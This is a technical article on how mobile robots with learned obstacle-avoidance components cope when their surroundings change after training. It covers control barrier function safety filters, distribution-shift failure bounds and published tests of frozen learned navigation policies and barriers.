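# Learned obstacle avoidance in mobile robots when the environment changes over time

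## How mobile robots learn to avoid obstacles, and how their surroundings change

A mobile robot is a machine that moves itself on wheels, legs or rotors. Autonomous ones do so without a driver, rails or guide wires, for example to carry linen and medicines through a hospital or pallets through a warehouse. They have to avoid walls, furniture and people, and for most of the field's history engineers wrote the rules for that by hand. Some robots now use machine learning for part of the job, which means that a program's behaviour comes from examples. The examples usually date from before the robot starts work, and the robot may then run for months in a building where staff move chairs, close off doorways, change the lamps and buy new trolleys. The learned parts may no longer prevent collisions after such changes, and retraining them on newer examples may not make the robot safer, since retraining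 can introduce faults of its own. The evidence is hard to combine because robots with long service records have mostly navigated by hand-designed methods, while studies of learned navigation are mostly short.

### One command, from the sensors to the wheels

Suppose a nurse sends a delivery robot from the hospital pharmacy to a ward. *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines the general problem as finding the sequence of motion commands a₀, a₁, a₂, … that minimises a cost J(E, s, g). Here E is the environment, s is the start (the pharmacy) and g is the goal (the ward). The cost can include travel time, closeness to obstacles or the comfort of people nearby. E matters most for what follows. The robot knows its environment only through its current sensor readings and whatever it has stored from earlier. Searching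 over every small movement for the whole trip would take too much computing, so most systems split the work into steps.

Obstacle avoidance starts with sensing. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, and a depth camera measures the distance to each point in an image. An ordinary camera records colour and texture but not distance. Measuring distance requires no learning, but detecting a person or a bed in a camera image nearly always does.

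Next the robot estimates where it is (localisation) by matching its readings to a stored map and adding up its own movements. It usually does this with hand-designed statistical filters. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) describes learned additions, such as methods that predict how a place will look in another season.

The robot then needs a map of which floor is free, commonly a costmap, a grid in which each cell holds the cost of driving through it. Some cells get their values from a stored plan of the walls and others from live sensor readings. *Adaptive Cost-Map-based Path Planning in Partially Unknown Environments with Movable Obstacles* (2025) explains that Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation system, marks each laser return as an impassable cell and removes the mark when the obstacle moves or disappears from the scanner's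 view. The *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017), written for Nav2's predecessor, adds that sensors mark and clear obstacles only within a set range. A mark made this morning at the far end of the corridor can therefore stay in the grid until the robot comes back.

A route planner, or global planner, searches the grid for the best path to the ward and passes it on as a string of waypoints. It commonly treats the robot as a point and ignores fine detail. A local planner then sets the robot's speeds to reach the nearest waypoint, using a more detailed picture of the few metres around the robot. The dynamic window approach, a long-standing hand-designed method, considers the speeds and turning rates that the motors can reach in the next instant, projects a short path for each combination, and picks the best-scoring path that avoids obstacles. Researchers have applied learning far more often to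 local planning than to global planning. Xiao and colleagues found 13 papers in which researchers had replaced one planning subsystem with a learned one, 12 on local planning and one on global planning.

Before the command reaches the motors, it may pass through a safety filter, which changes it only as much as needed to meet a safety condition. One type uses a control barrier function, a function of the robot's state that is non-negative wherever the robot is safe. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (Dharmadhikari, Khedekar and colleagues, 2026) uses such a filter as a last resort on flying robots and computes it directly from range measurements, without learning.

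The emergency stop comes last and is usually hand-designed and deliberately simple. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023) describes the Collision Monitor, which watches zones around the robot and slows or stops it when enough sensor returns fall inside one, bypassing the planners. *Safe-ROS* (2025) assigns the stop to a separate function that its developers formally verified. Many industrial robots also carry a certified laser scanner for emergency stops.

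These steps run in parallel at different speeds. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a drone typically detects objects about 30 times a second, plans its trajectory about 10 times, and updates its three-dimensional map only about twice. Some components of the same robot therefore work from older information than others.

### Three things a robot can learn from examples

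An obstacle detector takes a camera image or a laser scan and outputs the positions of objects, such as people and beds. A hand-designed planner can then plan a path around them. An engineer can see the detector's mistakes by comparing its list of objects with the scene.

A navigation policy turns sensor readings directly into motion commands, replacing the local planner and sometimes the whole chain. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes the largest versions, navigation foundation models, which developers train on mixed data from many robots and places and then use on new robots and in new places. These models may not produce a list of objects to inspect. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) tested a policy called COMPASS on a warehouse robot and noted that it does not show where the obstacles it reacts to are.

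Researchers can also train a network to serve as the barrier function in a safety filter, instead of deriving a formula. The network learns from examples of safe and unsafe states, and the filter checks the number it outputs. An error in this network is a different kind of error from a detector's, because it shifts the boundary between permitted and forbidden commands.

All three count as learned safety components when their output is meant to prevent collisions. They are much more common in research than in deployed robots. Of the 74 papers that Xiao and colleagues surveyed, 43 replaced the whole navigation pipeline with a learned system. Of the 46 that addressed ordinary collision-free travel to a goal, only eight showed an improvement over hand-designed methods. That count is six years old, and the gap between learned and hand-designed methods has narrowed since, but *Advances, challenges,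 and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) reports that navigation learned by imitation is still less robust than classical approaches.

### Training before work, and updating afterwards

Most learned components are produced by what *Towards Long-term Autonomy* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2022) calls offline learning. Engineers collect a fixed training set of examples, usually label them by hand, train the model and then leave it unchanged for as long as the robot operates. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples well. It does not guarantee that the model will work in situations the examples leave out.

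Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot now meets. Training sets can have large gaps. For example, Yan and colleagues cite a count that found only one foggy scene among the 328,000 labelled pictures in COCO, a standard collection.

In the COMPASS trials, a change in surroundings sharply reduced a robot's success rate. Idealworks, which makes the robot, and NVIDIA, which makes COMPASS and trained the policy in simulated warehouses and offices, ran the trials themselves. In a real Idealworks test hall with an empty floor, the robot reached its goal every time. When other robots and dollies blocked the route in a serpentine pattern, it reached the goal in 6.7% of about 30 trials, and its separate safety scanner stopped it roughly 21 times per trial. Idealworks' own hand-designed system, which uses a map and lidar while COMPASS uses one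 camera, succeeded in every trial.

The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, newer set of examples. Abi Hana and colleagues fine-tuned the policy's base on recordings from a simulated copy of the hall and retrained the layer on top of it in that simulation. The success rate among the obstacles rose to 54.8%. Adding photorealistic versions of the same recordings to the training set raised it to 83.3%. The 54.8% version had no collisions in that scenario, but the 83.3% version averaged 0.24 per trial, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that any collision ends a trial as a failure. A robot can also fail by stopping short of an obstacle and running out of time, so a higher success rate is not by itself evidence of greater safety. The test also moved the robot to a new place for a short series of trials, so it offers little evidence of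 how the policy would perform in the same hall a year later.

Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on new examples. This happens because the same weights serve the old and new examples, and ordinary fine-tuning changes them only to reduce errors on the new ones, without checking whether errors on the old ones rise. If a hospital fine-tunes its detector on photographs of new trolleys, for example, the updated detector could find the trolleys but miss wheelchairs. This would be a safety regression, meaning that the updated version fails to handle a hazard that the old version handled. To limit forgetting, engineers can mix stored old examples into the later training, a technique known as replay memory.

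### How a corridor changes

Kunze and colleagues sort change by time scale, and all of their types occur in the hospital corridor. Short-term change happens within the robot's field of view, as when a porter pushes a bed past. Medium-term change happens between visits; their example is furniture that is moved while the robot is elsewhere. Long-term change includes the seasons, plant growth and wear to surfaces. Indoors, that might mean low winter sun through the windows or a floor that has lost its shine. Yan and colleagues add that some change is regular and some random. For example, it may be possible to predict when a corridor will fill up, but not the path of any one person in it.

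New kinds of object are a further difficulty. Kunze and colleagues call a setting "open world" if things can appear in it that nobody described to the robot beforehand. Such things appear even in ordinary places. Before Idealworks could fine-tune COMPASS for its hall, its engineers had to add two object classes that the released model lacked, the dolly and the company's own robot.

Environment drift is the lasting change in obstacle positions, types or appearance that has built up since training. A permanent new parking bay for hospital beds counts as drift, but a porter passing with a bed does not. The survey by Kunze and colleagues covers robots that ran for days to years, and in most fields these robots had learning only partly built in, or not at all. It excludes factories and warehouses because operators there largely control what changes. A robot's good record in a warehouse is therefore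 weak evidence of how well it would work in a hospital.

### Sensed positions and stored positions

The harm from drift depends on where a component gets its obstacle positions. For example, a chair might stand by the ward door throughout the robot's training, and a cleaner might then move it two metres down the corridor.

A detector that computes positions from each new camera frame or laser scan can handle a chair that has been moved. The chair looks the same but appears in a different part of the image, and the local planner steers around it without anyone having to update anything.

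A component that has stored the chair's old position behaves differently. The position may be stored in a map, where an engineer can look it up, in a memory of earlier visits, or in a network's weights. Suppose engineers trained a policy on hundreds of runs through this corridor. Training favours any cue that predicts the right command, and the door frame predicts the swerve as well as the chair does. The policy might therefore swerve at the door, where nothing now stands, and drive straight at the chair. A barrier function trained on floor coordinates would also fail, because its value would stay positive at the chair's new position and the filter would let the command through. The robot makes a needless detour around the old position and can collide with the chair at the new one. Both errors persist until a person or the robot updates the stored information. *Object- and Task-Aware Active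 Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which the robot made the update. Over four visits to an office, researchers moved a large shelf nearer to a table or further from it, and each time the robot had to inspect the area again and correct its map before it replanned. A network's weights have no such entry to correct, and often the only way to find out whether a policy has learned the chair's position is to move the chair and run the robot again.

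If the hospital replaces the chair with a low foam seat the colour of the floor, unlike anything in the training set, a camera-based detector may miss it even in a current frame. A component that stores obstacle positions has no record of the seat either. Fresh sensor data only corrects errors about where obstacles are. A laser scanner with hand-designed software is less prone to this failure because it treats an obstacle as an occupied cell regardless of appearance, although it can still miss glass or objects below the beam.

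Real robots combine components of both sorts so that one may catch what another misses. Dharmadhikari and colleagues did this because a robot that plans on its map alone has a single point of failure. In one field test they put unmapped obstacles in the robot's planned path, and the layers that use live depth readings steered the robot clear of them. That protection depends on the last layer's input. A filter that reads raw distances can stop the robot in front of the foam seat, but one that takes obstacle positions from the learned detector will miss whatever the detector misses.

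## What a mathematical safety guarantee assumes about obstacle positions

Unlike obstacle detectors and navigation policies, a safety filter built on a control barrier function comes with a theorem. If the function h meets certain conditions, the filter keeps the robot out of every obstacle, whether an engineer derived h or a network learned it. One condition is that the obstacles are at the positions encoded in h. Moving a chair violates that condition, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though the rest of the proof is still valid.

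### The barrier condition

Let x be the robot's state (its position and heading and, for a heavy robot, its speed) and let u be the command it receives. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 make up the safe set. A robot moves continuously, so it can leave the safe set only through a state where h is zero. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace the theory to Nagumo's result from the 1940s that a system stays in such a set exactly when h never decreases at the boundary. A rule that applies only at the boundary is of little use in practice. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that it would let the robot approach the boundary at full speed.

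The modern condition therefore applies at every state. Some allowed command must keep the rate of change of h, written ḣ, at or above −α·h:

max over allowed u of ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x)

Here α is a positive constant with the unit "per second". The general theory also allows other increasing functions of h in place of α·h. The inequality lets h fall quickly far from an obstacle, where h is large, but only slowly close to one, and not at all at the boundary. If every command the robot carries out satisfies the inequality, then h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt). This bound is never negative for a robot that starts in the safe set, so the robot stays there.

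The theorem of Ames and colleagues requires that the commands do not jump as the state changes and that h is not flat at its boundary. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows why flatness matters. With h = −x², the only safe point is x = 0. A robot moving at constant speed satisfies the inequality at that point, because h is flat there, but it leaves the safe set at once. The example is artificial, but training a network does not prove that it has no flat spots.

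### How the filter uses it

The planner proposes a command, and the filter searches for the closest command that satisfies ḣ ≥ −α·h. For most robot models this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

Sometimes no allowed command satisfies the inequality, so the problem has no solution. Developers commonly let the filter violate the inequality but penalise the violation heavily, so that the robot always receives a command. Derajić notes that the guarantee applies only while the violation is zero.

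If an obstacle moves, h changes even when the robot stands still. The left side of the inequality needs another term, the rate at which the obstacle's motion changes h. *Obstacle Avoidance for Unicycle-Modelled Mobile Robots with Time-varying Control Barrier Functions* (2023) derives this term for wheeled robots as the sensitivity of h to the obstacle's position multiplied by the obstacle's velocity. Suppose a robot is 1 m from a bed, h is the distance between them and α is 1 per second. The filter lets the robot approach a parked bed at up to 1.0 m/s, but only 0.7 m/s if a porter is pushing the bed towards the robot at 0.3 m/s.

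The filter needs the obstacle's velocity, which the controller in *Decoupled Design of Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions via Equivariances* (2025) estimates from the difference between the obstacle's previous and current positions. *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2024) adds the condition that obstacles must move at speeds compatible with what the robot can do, because no filter can prevent a collision with an obstacle, such as a bed, that approaches faster than the robot can get out of the way.

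The velocity term does not correct for environment drift. A chair that a cleaner moved overnight is stationary each time the robot passes, so its velocity is zero both times even though its assumed position is now wrong.

### What has to be true of a learned barrier

The inequality must hold at every state the robot might reach, but training tests it only at sampled states. Low average error is not enough, because a network that overestimates h by 5 cm everywhere moves the boundary 5 cm into the obstacle. Derajić also warns that accurate values of h do not imply accurate slopes, which the filter needs to calculate how each command will change h.

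A partial remedy is to have the network learn less. The software computes the distance c to the sensed obstacles directly, and the network supplies only a non-negative correction r, so that h = c − r. The correction accounts for what distance leaves out, mainly the room the robot needs to brake or turn. Because r can only lower h, the network cannot mark a point inside a sensed obstacle as safe, however badly it performs, but it can still make r too small.

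A correct h also depends on a correct model of how the robot moves, so drift can break the guarantee even if no obstacle moves. Derajić's example is a robot that approaches a wall at speed v and can brake at a rate of at most a. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so the largest valid barrier is the robot's distance from the wall minus v²/(2a). At 1 m/s with a = 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.5 m. If a newly polished floor halves the robot's grip, it needs 1.0 m. Under the old h, a robot 0.7 m from the wall still counts as safe, although it can no longer avoid a collision.

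Control theorists have ways to handle modest errors of this kind. Wang and colleagues keep an approximate model of the robot and train a network to predict the difference between the true rate of change of h and the rate the model gives. They tested the method in simulation, on a robot that steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the robot stays within a somewhat larger set than the intended one. For instance, if α is 1 per second, the robot can reverse, and its actual speed differs from its commanded speed by up to 0.1 m/s, it can overshoot the boundary by at most 10 cm, so a margin of that width around each obstacle is enough.

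Finally, the safe set must not contain any state in which the robot touches an obstacle. If h encodes fixed obstacle positions, this requirement fails when an obstacle moves.

### A chair that has moved 80 centimetres

Take a robot small enough to treat as a point, moving along a line and carrying out speed commands at once. The obstacle is a round chair of radius 0.5 m. During training its centre stood at 2 m, so its near edge was at 1.5 m. Suppose the network learned the distance to that edge perfectly, so that h = 1.5 − p when the robot is at position p. Driving forward at speed u lowers h at the rate u, and with α equal to 1 per second the barrier condition becomes

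u ≤ 1.5 − p

At p = 0.5 m the filter allows 1.0 m/s. A cleaner then moves the chair so that its centre is at 1.2 m and its near edge at 0.7 m. The correct limit is now 0.7 − p, but the network has not been updated.

| Robot's position | Limit from the outdated filter | Correct limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.9 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.7 m (contact) | 0.8 m/s | 0 m/s |

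If the planner commands the highest speed the filter allows, a robot starting at 0.5 m hits the chair after 0.22 seconds at 0.8 m/s. With the correct limit, the same robot would be 7 cm from the chair after a second and would never reach it.

The outdated h stays positive throughout, and the commands satisfy the barrier condition at every instant, so an engineer who read the filter's log afterwards would find no violation. The theorem still holds, since the robot stayed in the set where h is non-negative, but that set now contains a chair.

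The outdated filter allows a contact speed of α times the distance the chair has moved towards the robot, so a shift of 10 cm allows a bump at 0.1 m/s. A safety margin subtracts its width from that distance, so a margin as wide as the shift removes the error, but an 80 cm margin around everything would close many doorways. If the chair moves away from the robot, the filter stops the robot short of floor that is now empty. Retraining h with the chair in its new place restores the guarantee until the chair moves again.

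### Measuring from the obstacle instead of the floor

A better remedy is to leave positions on the floor out of h. The network instead trains on s, the gap between the robot and the edge of the chair as the robot's sensors currently measure it. In the example, it learns h = s. With the robot at 0.5 m and the chair in its new place, the sensors measure a gap of 0.2 m and the filter allows 0.2 m/s, without retraining. The same network works for every chair in the building. A robot facing five chairs evaluates h five times and looks for a command that satisfies all five inequalities.

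Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, ask when this is legitimate. Their answer is a condition called closure: the relative coordinates and the command must together determine how those coordinates change. If z stands for the relative coordinates, there must be one function F such that

ż = F(z, u)

for every obstacle and every state of the robot. On the line this holds, because the gap shrinks at exactly the commanded speed.

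For a robot moving across a floor, a barrier function needs more than the distance to an obstacle. If two wheeled robots are 1 m from a chair and moving forward at the same speed, one facing the chair and the other about to drive past it, the distance is shrinking at that instant only for the first. A barrier function trained on distance alone would have to give both robots the same value, even though only the first is heading for a collision. Adding the chair's direction relative to the robot solves this problem for a robot that obeys speed and turning commands.

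Bhave and Khound give the example of a drone flying in a vertical plane. When it approaches an obstacle from below, it can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it. From above, it can brake harder by using its rotors. Coordinates that omit the obstacle's direction do not distinguish between the two approaches. In simulated fast approaches from below, there were 65 starts from which braking could have prevented a collision. The drone still collided from 16 of them with a barrier trained on such coordinates, and from 5 with a barrier that included the direction.

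Coordinates that do not close may still be usable. Under what Bhave and Khound call generalised closure, the designer lists all the values that the missing information could take, given the coordinates, and requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst of them:

min over missing information ξ of [ max over allowed u of ḣ(z, u, ξ) ] ≥ −α·h(z)

This is sound but cautious. A drone that does not know the obstacle's direction must assume the weaker braking everywhere.

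They also give a test that a designer can apply before training. The designer adds the number of quantities in the robot's state to the number that describe an obstacle, then subtracts the number of independent ways of shifting or turning the whole scene that leave the physics and the commands unchanged. If the coordinates contain fewer independent quantities than the result, symmetry cannot guarantee closure, and the designer has to check it directly. For the simple wheeled robot, the state has three quantities (two for position and one for heading), a round obstacle has three (two for its centre and one for its radius), and the scene can move in three independent ways (two shifts and one turn). The result is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3, and distance, direction and radius are enough. For Bhave and Khound's quadrotor drone, the result is 12. They tried one set of coordinates with nine independent quantities,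 which did not close, and one with twelve, which did.

### What Bhave and Khound prove, and what they sample

The main theorem concerns any function h of the relative coordinates that meets two requirements over a bounded region. It must be negative wherever the robot is inside an obstacle or the margin around it, and it must satisfy the barrier condition near its boundary, even in the worst case of any missing information. Any such function is a valid barrier for every obstacle on every map, with no further check. A second result shows that the robot stays out of all the obstacles until it leaves the bounded region.

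The second result assumes that the filter acts continuously and that one command can satisfy the inequalities for all obstacles at once, which two chairs on opposite sides of a robot could prevent. The obstacles throughout are stationary spheres, and the trained networks handle radii from about 0.6 to 1.5 m, so an engineer would have to cover a parked hospital bed with several spheres.

None of this shows that a particular trained network meets the requirements. Bhave and Khound checked that by sampling, and they describe the result as a statistical estimate. For the two simpler vehicles, they drew small boxes of relative coordinates at random and used a method that can certify a whole box at once. It certified the barrier condition on 99.6% of 1,583 boxes for a point mass that obeys acceleration commands, and on 97.2% of 1,431 boxes for the drone in a vertical plane. An uncertified box may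 or may not contain a violation. For the quadrotor, they tested only individual states. The network with closed coordinates satisfied the condition at 99.1% of sampled hovering states near the boundary, and the network with nine quantities did so at 69.6%.

The theorem requires its condition to hold at every state in the region. Meeting the condition at 99% of states does not mean a 99% chance of a safe trip, because one trip passes through many states, and a filter that is holding a robot back keeps it near the boundary, where violations matter most.

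The controller in the runs also held each command for 0.05 seconds, whereas the proof assumes continuous adjustment. In some quadrotor runs h became negative, and the drone entered the 40 cm margin by up to 25 cm. No quadrotor run that started from rest under the full controller ended in a collision, but Bhave and Khound credit that partly to a forward simulation of each command and an emergency brake, neither of which they certified. Each run lasted at most 30 simulated seconds, so the runs don't test the controller over months of service.

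Even with relative coordinates, the robot must still detect the obstacles. The theorem takes each obstacle's position and radius as given. On a real robot, these come from sensors and often from a learned detector, which may miss an obstacle such as the low foam seat by the ward door.

Derajić states the missing assumption that, at every moment, any obstacle the robot has not yet perceived must be far enough away for the robot to avoid it once it comes into view. He treats this as a requirement on the sensors and the operating speed, because no controller can act on information it does not have. Suppose the robot on the polished floor, which needs 1.0 m to stop from 1 m/s, rounds a corner at that speed and first detects a parked trolley 0.8 m away. If it has no room to steer aside, it will hit the trolley, however good its barrier function is.

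Each new set of readings can also shrink the safe set while the robot is near its edge, leaving the robot outside it even if the robot has obeyed the old inequality until then. This can happen even when the robot could avoid the newly seen obstacle if it were the only one, because the manoeuvre may lead into an obstacle the robot already knew about. The software therefore has to check at each update that the robot is still in the safe set, or keep an extra margin.

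### A bound for any learned component

A detector or a navigation policy has no barrier condition to check, so theory instead offers a bound on how often the robot fails. The basic version of this bound assumes that future situations come from the same source as the tested ones. For example, *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) derives guarantees for new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments, and weaker ones for distributions within a stated distance of it. Conformal prediction, a related statistical method that some monitors use, makes a similar assumption.

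One common measure of such distance is the total variation distance. Take any event, compare its probability among the old situations with its probability among the new ones, and note the difference. The total variation distance is the largest difference that any event can produce. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. "The robot fails" is itself an event, provided that the robot's software has not changed, so its probability can rise by at most the total variation distance:

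new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + total variation distance

Suppose a robot fails in 1% of the situations it meets in a hospital. The hospital then refits a ward, so that 10% of the situations are of a kind the robot never met before and the other 90% are unchanged. The total variation distance is 0.10, so by the formula, the new failure rate is at most 11%. The split between familiar and new situations gives a slightly tighter bound. The familiar situations contribute 0.9 × 1% = 0.9% to the failure rate, and the new ones contribute between 0%, if the robot handles them all, and 10%, if it fails in all of them. The overall failure rate is therefore between 0.9% and 10.9%.

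For a robot that meets 1,000 situations a day, that means between 9 and 109 failures. The lower figure is slightly better than before the refit and the upper one is about eleven times worse, so a hospital could not use this range to decide whether to keep the robot running. The range is wide because the calculation uses no information about how the robot behaves in the new situations. A moved chair produces the same distance whether the robot uses a detector that locates the chair in each new image or a policy that has memorised where it stood, though the robot with the memorised policy is far more likely to hit it.

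More testing in the old surroundings does not help much. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives a way to bound a robot's failure rate from a finite number of trials when the rate in use may exceed the rate in the trials by up to a stated allowance. In effect, the method adds the whole allowance to the ordinary bound. A robot with no failures in 300 trials has a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, and an allowance of 10 percentage points raises that bound to 11%. With 3,000 faultless trials the bound falls only to 10.1%, and no number of trials can bring it below 10%.

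Somebody also has to specify the allowance, which Vincent and colleagues concede "may be challenging". The 10% in the example came from counting new situations as if they were labeled. The total variation distance can be far larger when measured on raw camera images. New lamps change every image the robot receives, which could push the distance close to 1. The bound would then allow any failure rate, even if the detector worked as well as before.

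Trials in the refitted ward are far more informative. If the robot completed 300 trials there without a failure, each in a randomly chosen situation of the new kind, its failure rate in such situations would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. Since these situations make up a tenth of those the robot meets, the upper limit on its overall failure rate would fall from 10.9% to about 1.0%.

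## Tests of learned components left unchanged after training

To test directly how changed surroundings affect a learned component, researchers train it, freeze its weights, move the obstacles or the robot, and count the failures. They have tested barrier functions and whole navigation policies this way. Many of these tests were in simulation, and most runs on real robots lasted minutes.

### One cylinder, four positions, or any cylinder

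In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) trained three barrier functions for a simulated Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. They varied how much the obstacle could change while keeping most of the method the same, which makes the study useful here even though an arm is not a mobile robot.

The planner does not work on joint angles directly. A neural network first compresses the arm's joint angles and hand position into a code of seven numbers, called the latent space, and the planner moves through this code in small steps towards the target. After each step, a filter checks a stepwise version of the barrier condition:

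B(after the step) ≥ (1 − α)·B(before the step)

Here B is the learned barrier function, and α is the share of the safety margin that one step may use. If a step breaks the condition, the filter shifts the code in the direction that increases B fastest.

The obstacles were cylinders. The first barrier covered a single fixed cylinder, so it received only the code. The second also received the cylinder's position, and was tested on four positions. The third received the position, height and radius of cylinders chosen at random. Ravula and Ramesh ran 500 scenarios at each setting of α. A plan succeeded if the hand ended within 10 mm of the target and a separate geometric simulator detected no contact on the way.

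| Obstacle | Inputs to the barrier | Success at the best α | Reached the target | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed cylinder | 7 | 75.6% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| Four positions | 9 | 83.8% | 93.6% | 89.8% |
| Random cylinders | 11 | 33.0% | 69.4% | 39.8% |

About 10% of plans collided in the test with four positions, and about 60% in the test with random cylinders. The software gave the barrier the obstacle's true position each time, so the 83.8% is not evidence that a frozen barrier can handle a moved obstacle whose new position it has not been given. Ravula and Ramesh did not test the first barrier after moving the cylinder, which would have matched the case of the moved chair.

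### Two explanations for the 33%

Ravula and Ramesh offer two reasons for the poor result with random cylinders. The first is that 11 inputs are too many for the 15,000 simulated planning runs that supplied the training steps. Their other results count against a simple version of this explanation. Increasing the number of inputs from seven to nine raised the success rate. The classifier they set out to replace, which estimates the probability of a collision, also takes 11 inputs and has the same number and size of hidden layers, and it succeeded in 70.5% of 1,000 random scenarios. A network of that size can therefore learn well enough where random cylinders are.

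The comparison is confounded, though, because the classifier ran with a larger planning step and different planner weights. It also had less to learn, since a barrier must capture how B changes from one step to the next as well as which states are in collision. Having too few examples to learn those changes remains a possible cause.

The second explanation is covariate shift, a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. The training steps came from a planner that ignored obstacles, and once the filter corrects the steps, the arm passes through different states. As evidence, Ravula and Ramesh report that B averaged −0.28 before correction in the random scenarios, so the planner was often in states that the barrier classified as unsafe. The condition requires only a small improvement per step in those states. From B = −0.28 with α = 0.05,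 the next value only has to reach −0.266, and halving the violation at that rate takes about 14 steps.

But all three barriers were learned from a planner that ignored obstacles, including the one that reached 83.8%. The mismatch can explain the gap only if random cylinders made the mismatch much worse, and Ravula and Ramesh do not report the average of B for the other two settings. Their results for different values of α also fit poorly with the idea that the condition was too weak. At α = 1, the condition requires B ≥ 0 after every step, however unsafe the previous state was, yet only about 30% of plans avoided a collision at any α from 0.10 to 1. But a large α also lets the arm approach an obstacle more abruptly, which may have cancelled the benefit.

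A barrier that was inaccurate for random cylinders, for any reason, would produce similar figures. Two experiments could separate the explanations. One would train on steps from the corrected planner, and the other would train on many more steps from the original planner. Ravula and Ramesh propose the first as future work but ran neither.

### Filters that know the obstacle's true size

*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) trained three controllers for a simulated wheeled robot on 100 trajectories past a round obstacle with a radius of 6 m, then tested them on larger obstacles. A plain neural network collided. A network followed by a standard safety filter avoided the obstacle at every size, and so did BarrierNet, in which training also adjusts how strongly the filter restrains the robot. BarrierNet's paths stayed closer to those of the controller that produced the training examples.

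The comparison says little about how well learning copes with change. The plain network received the robot's state and destination but nothing about the obstacle, so it had no means of adapting, and it collided even at the 6 m it had trained on. Both filters used a formula written by hand:

h = (distance to the obstacle's centre)² − (obstacle's radius)²

The simulator supplied the true centre and radius. If the radius grows from 6 m to 7 m, h drops by 13 everywhere, and no learned weight has to change. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues show example trajectories but give no collision rates. They also note the limitation that the designer has to fix the number of safety constraints before training. This matters for drift because a corridor that gains a trolley needs a spare constraint for it.

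A filter can perform poorly even when it has the correct obstacle positions. In *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tuned a filter by hand for one simulated layout and found that the same setting sent the robot on a long detour in another. They warn that a fixed setting can also fail and let the robot hit an obstacle. They therefore trained a network to choose the setting from each obstacle's position and radius, and ran it in new simulated layouts without further training. The network also depends on another component to report the obstacles correctly.

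### A barrier learned from 40 minutes of driving

Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, tested a control barrier, frozen after training, on a real wheeled robot, the Freight, among pedestrians. They collected the training data by driving the robot by hand for 40 minutes, including about 25 minutes of deliberate failures. The barrier's inputs were the robot's own state and each pedestrian's recent positions.

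Most earlier methods apply the barrier condition during training to whatever command the driver gave. The condition only has to hold for the best available command, so a driver who is sometimes cautious and sometimes bold gives the network conflicting examples. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to find the safest command and applied the condition to that command instead. A third network estimates whether a state resembles the training data. On the robot, the software samples many commands, predicts where each one leads, discards those that lead to an unsafe or unfamiliar state, and chooses the remaining command that best moves the robot towards the goal.

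This robot succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, and the standard learned barrier in 14. Of the three hand-designed controllers, Nav2 succeeded in 26 runs and the other two in 24 each. The robot's lead over the standard learned barrier is too large to be luck, but its two-run lead over Nav2 is too small to show that this robot's learned barrier is safer than Nav2.

Both failures came from pedestrians who moved in ways the training data did not contain, and the check for unfamiliar states did not prevent them. This is a small case of distribution shift on a real robot, in people's behaviour rather than the room's layout. The conditions were also mild, since Yu and colleagues capped the speed at 0.22 m/s. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² stops within 2.4 cm from that speed, but needs 50 cm from 1 m/s. At the higher speed, an unexpected step by a pedestrian would leave far less room for error.

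### Navigation policies on unfamiliar streets

Researchers usually test whole policies by moving the robot to a place missing from the training set. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test on real robots. Its data come from small pavement robots that members of the public steer over the internet as a game. After cleaning, the dataset held 4,565 hours of driving from 161 locations in 35 countries. The policies take a camera image and the rough distance and direction to a goal, use no map, and output speed commands.

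Suomela and colleagues ran the frozen policies on four routes, in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, and excluded recordings made within 95 km of these routes from the training data. The routes were 250 to 400 m long and split into 30 segments in total. Each policy drove every route three times, on different dates and at different times of day. Together, the policies covered 125 km in 120 hours.

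To separate variety from quantity, they trained 21 policies on different numbers of locations and different amounts of data per location. With the total amount of data held at 128 hours, the failure rate fell with the number of locations N according to

failure rate = β·N^(−0.229)

where β is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−0.229), or 0.85, which is a cut of about 15%. By the same formula, halving the failure rate takes about 21 times as many locations. A developer with recordings from 64 places would need roughly 1,300, if the trend continued that far. More hours from the same places hardly helped, and the benefit seemed to be exhausted at about two hours per location.

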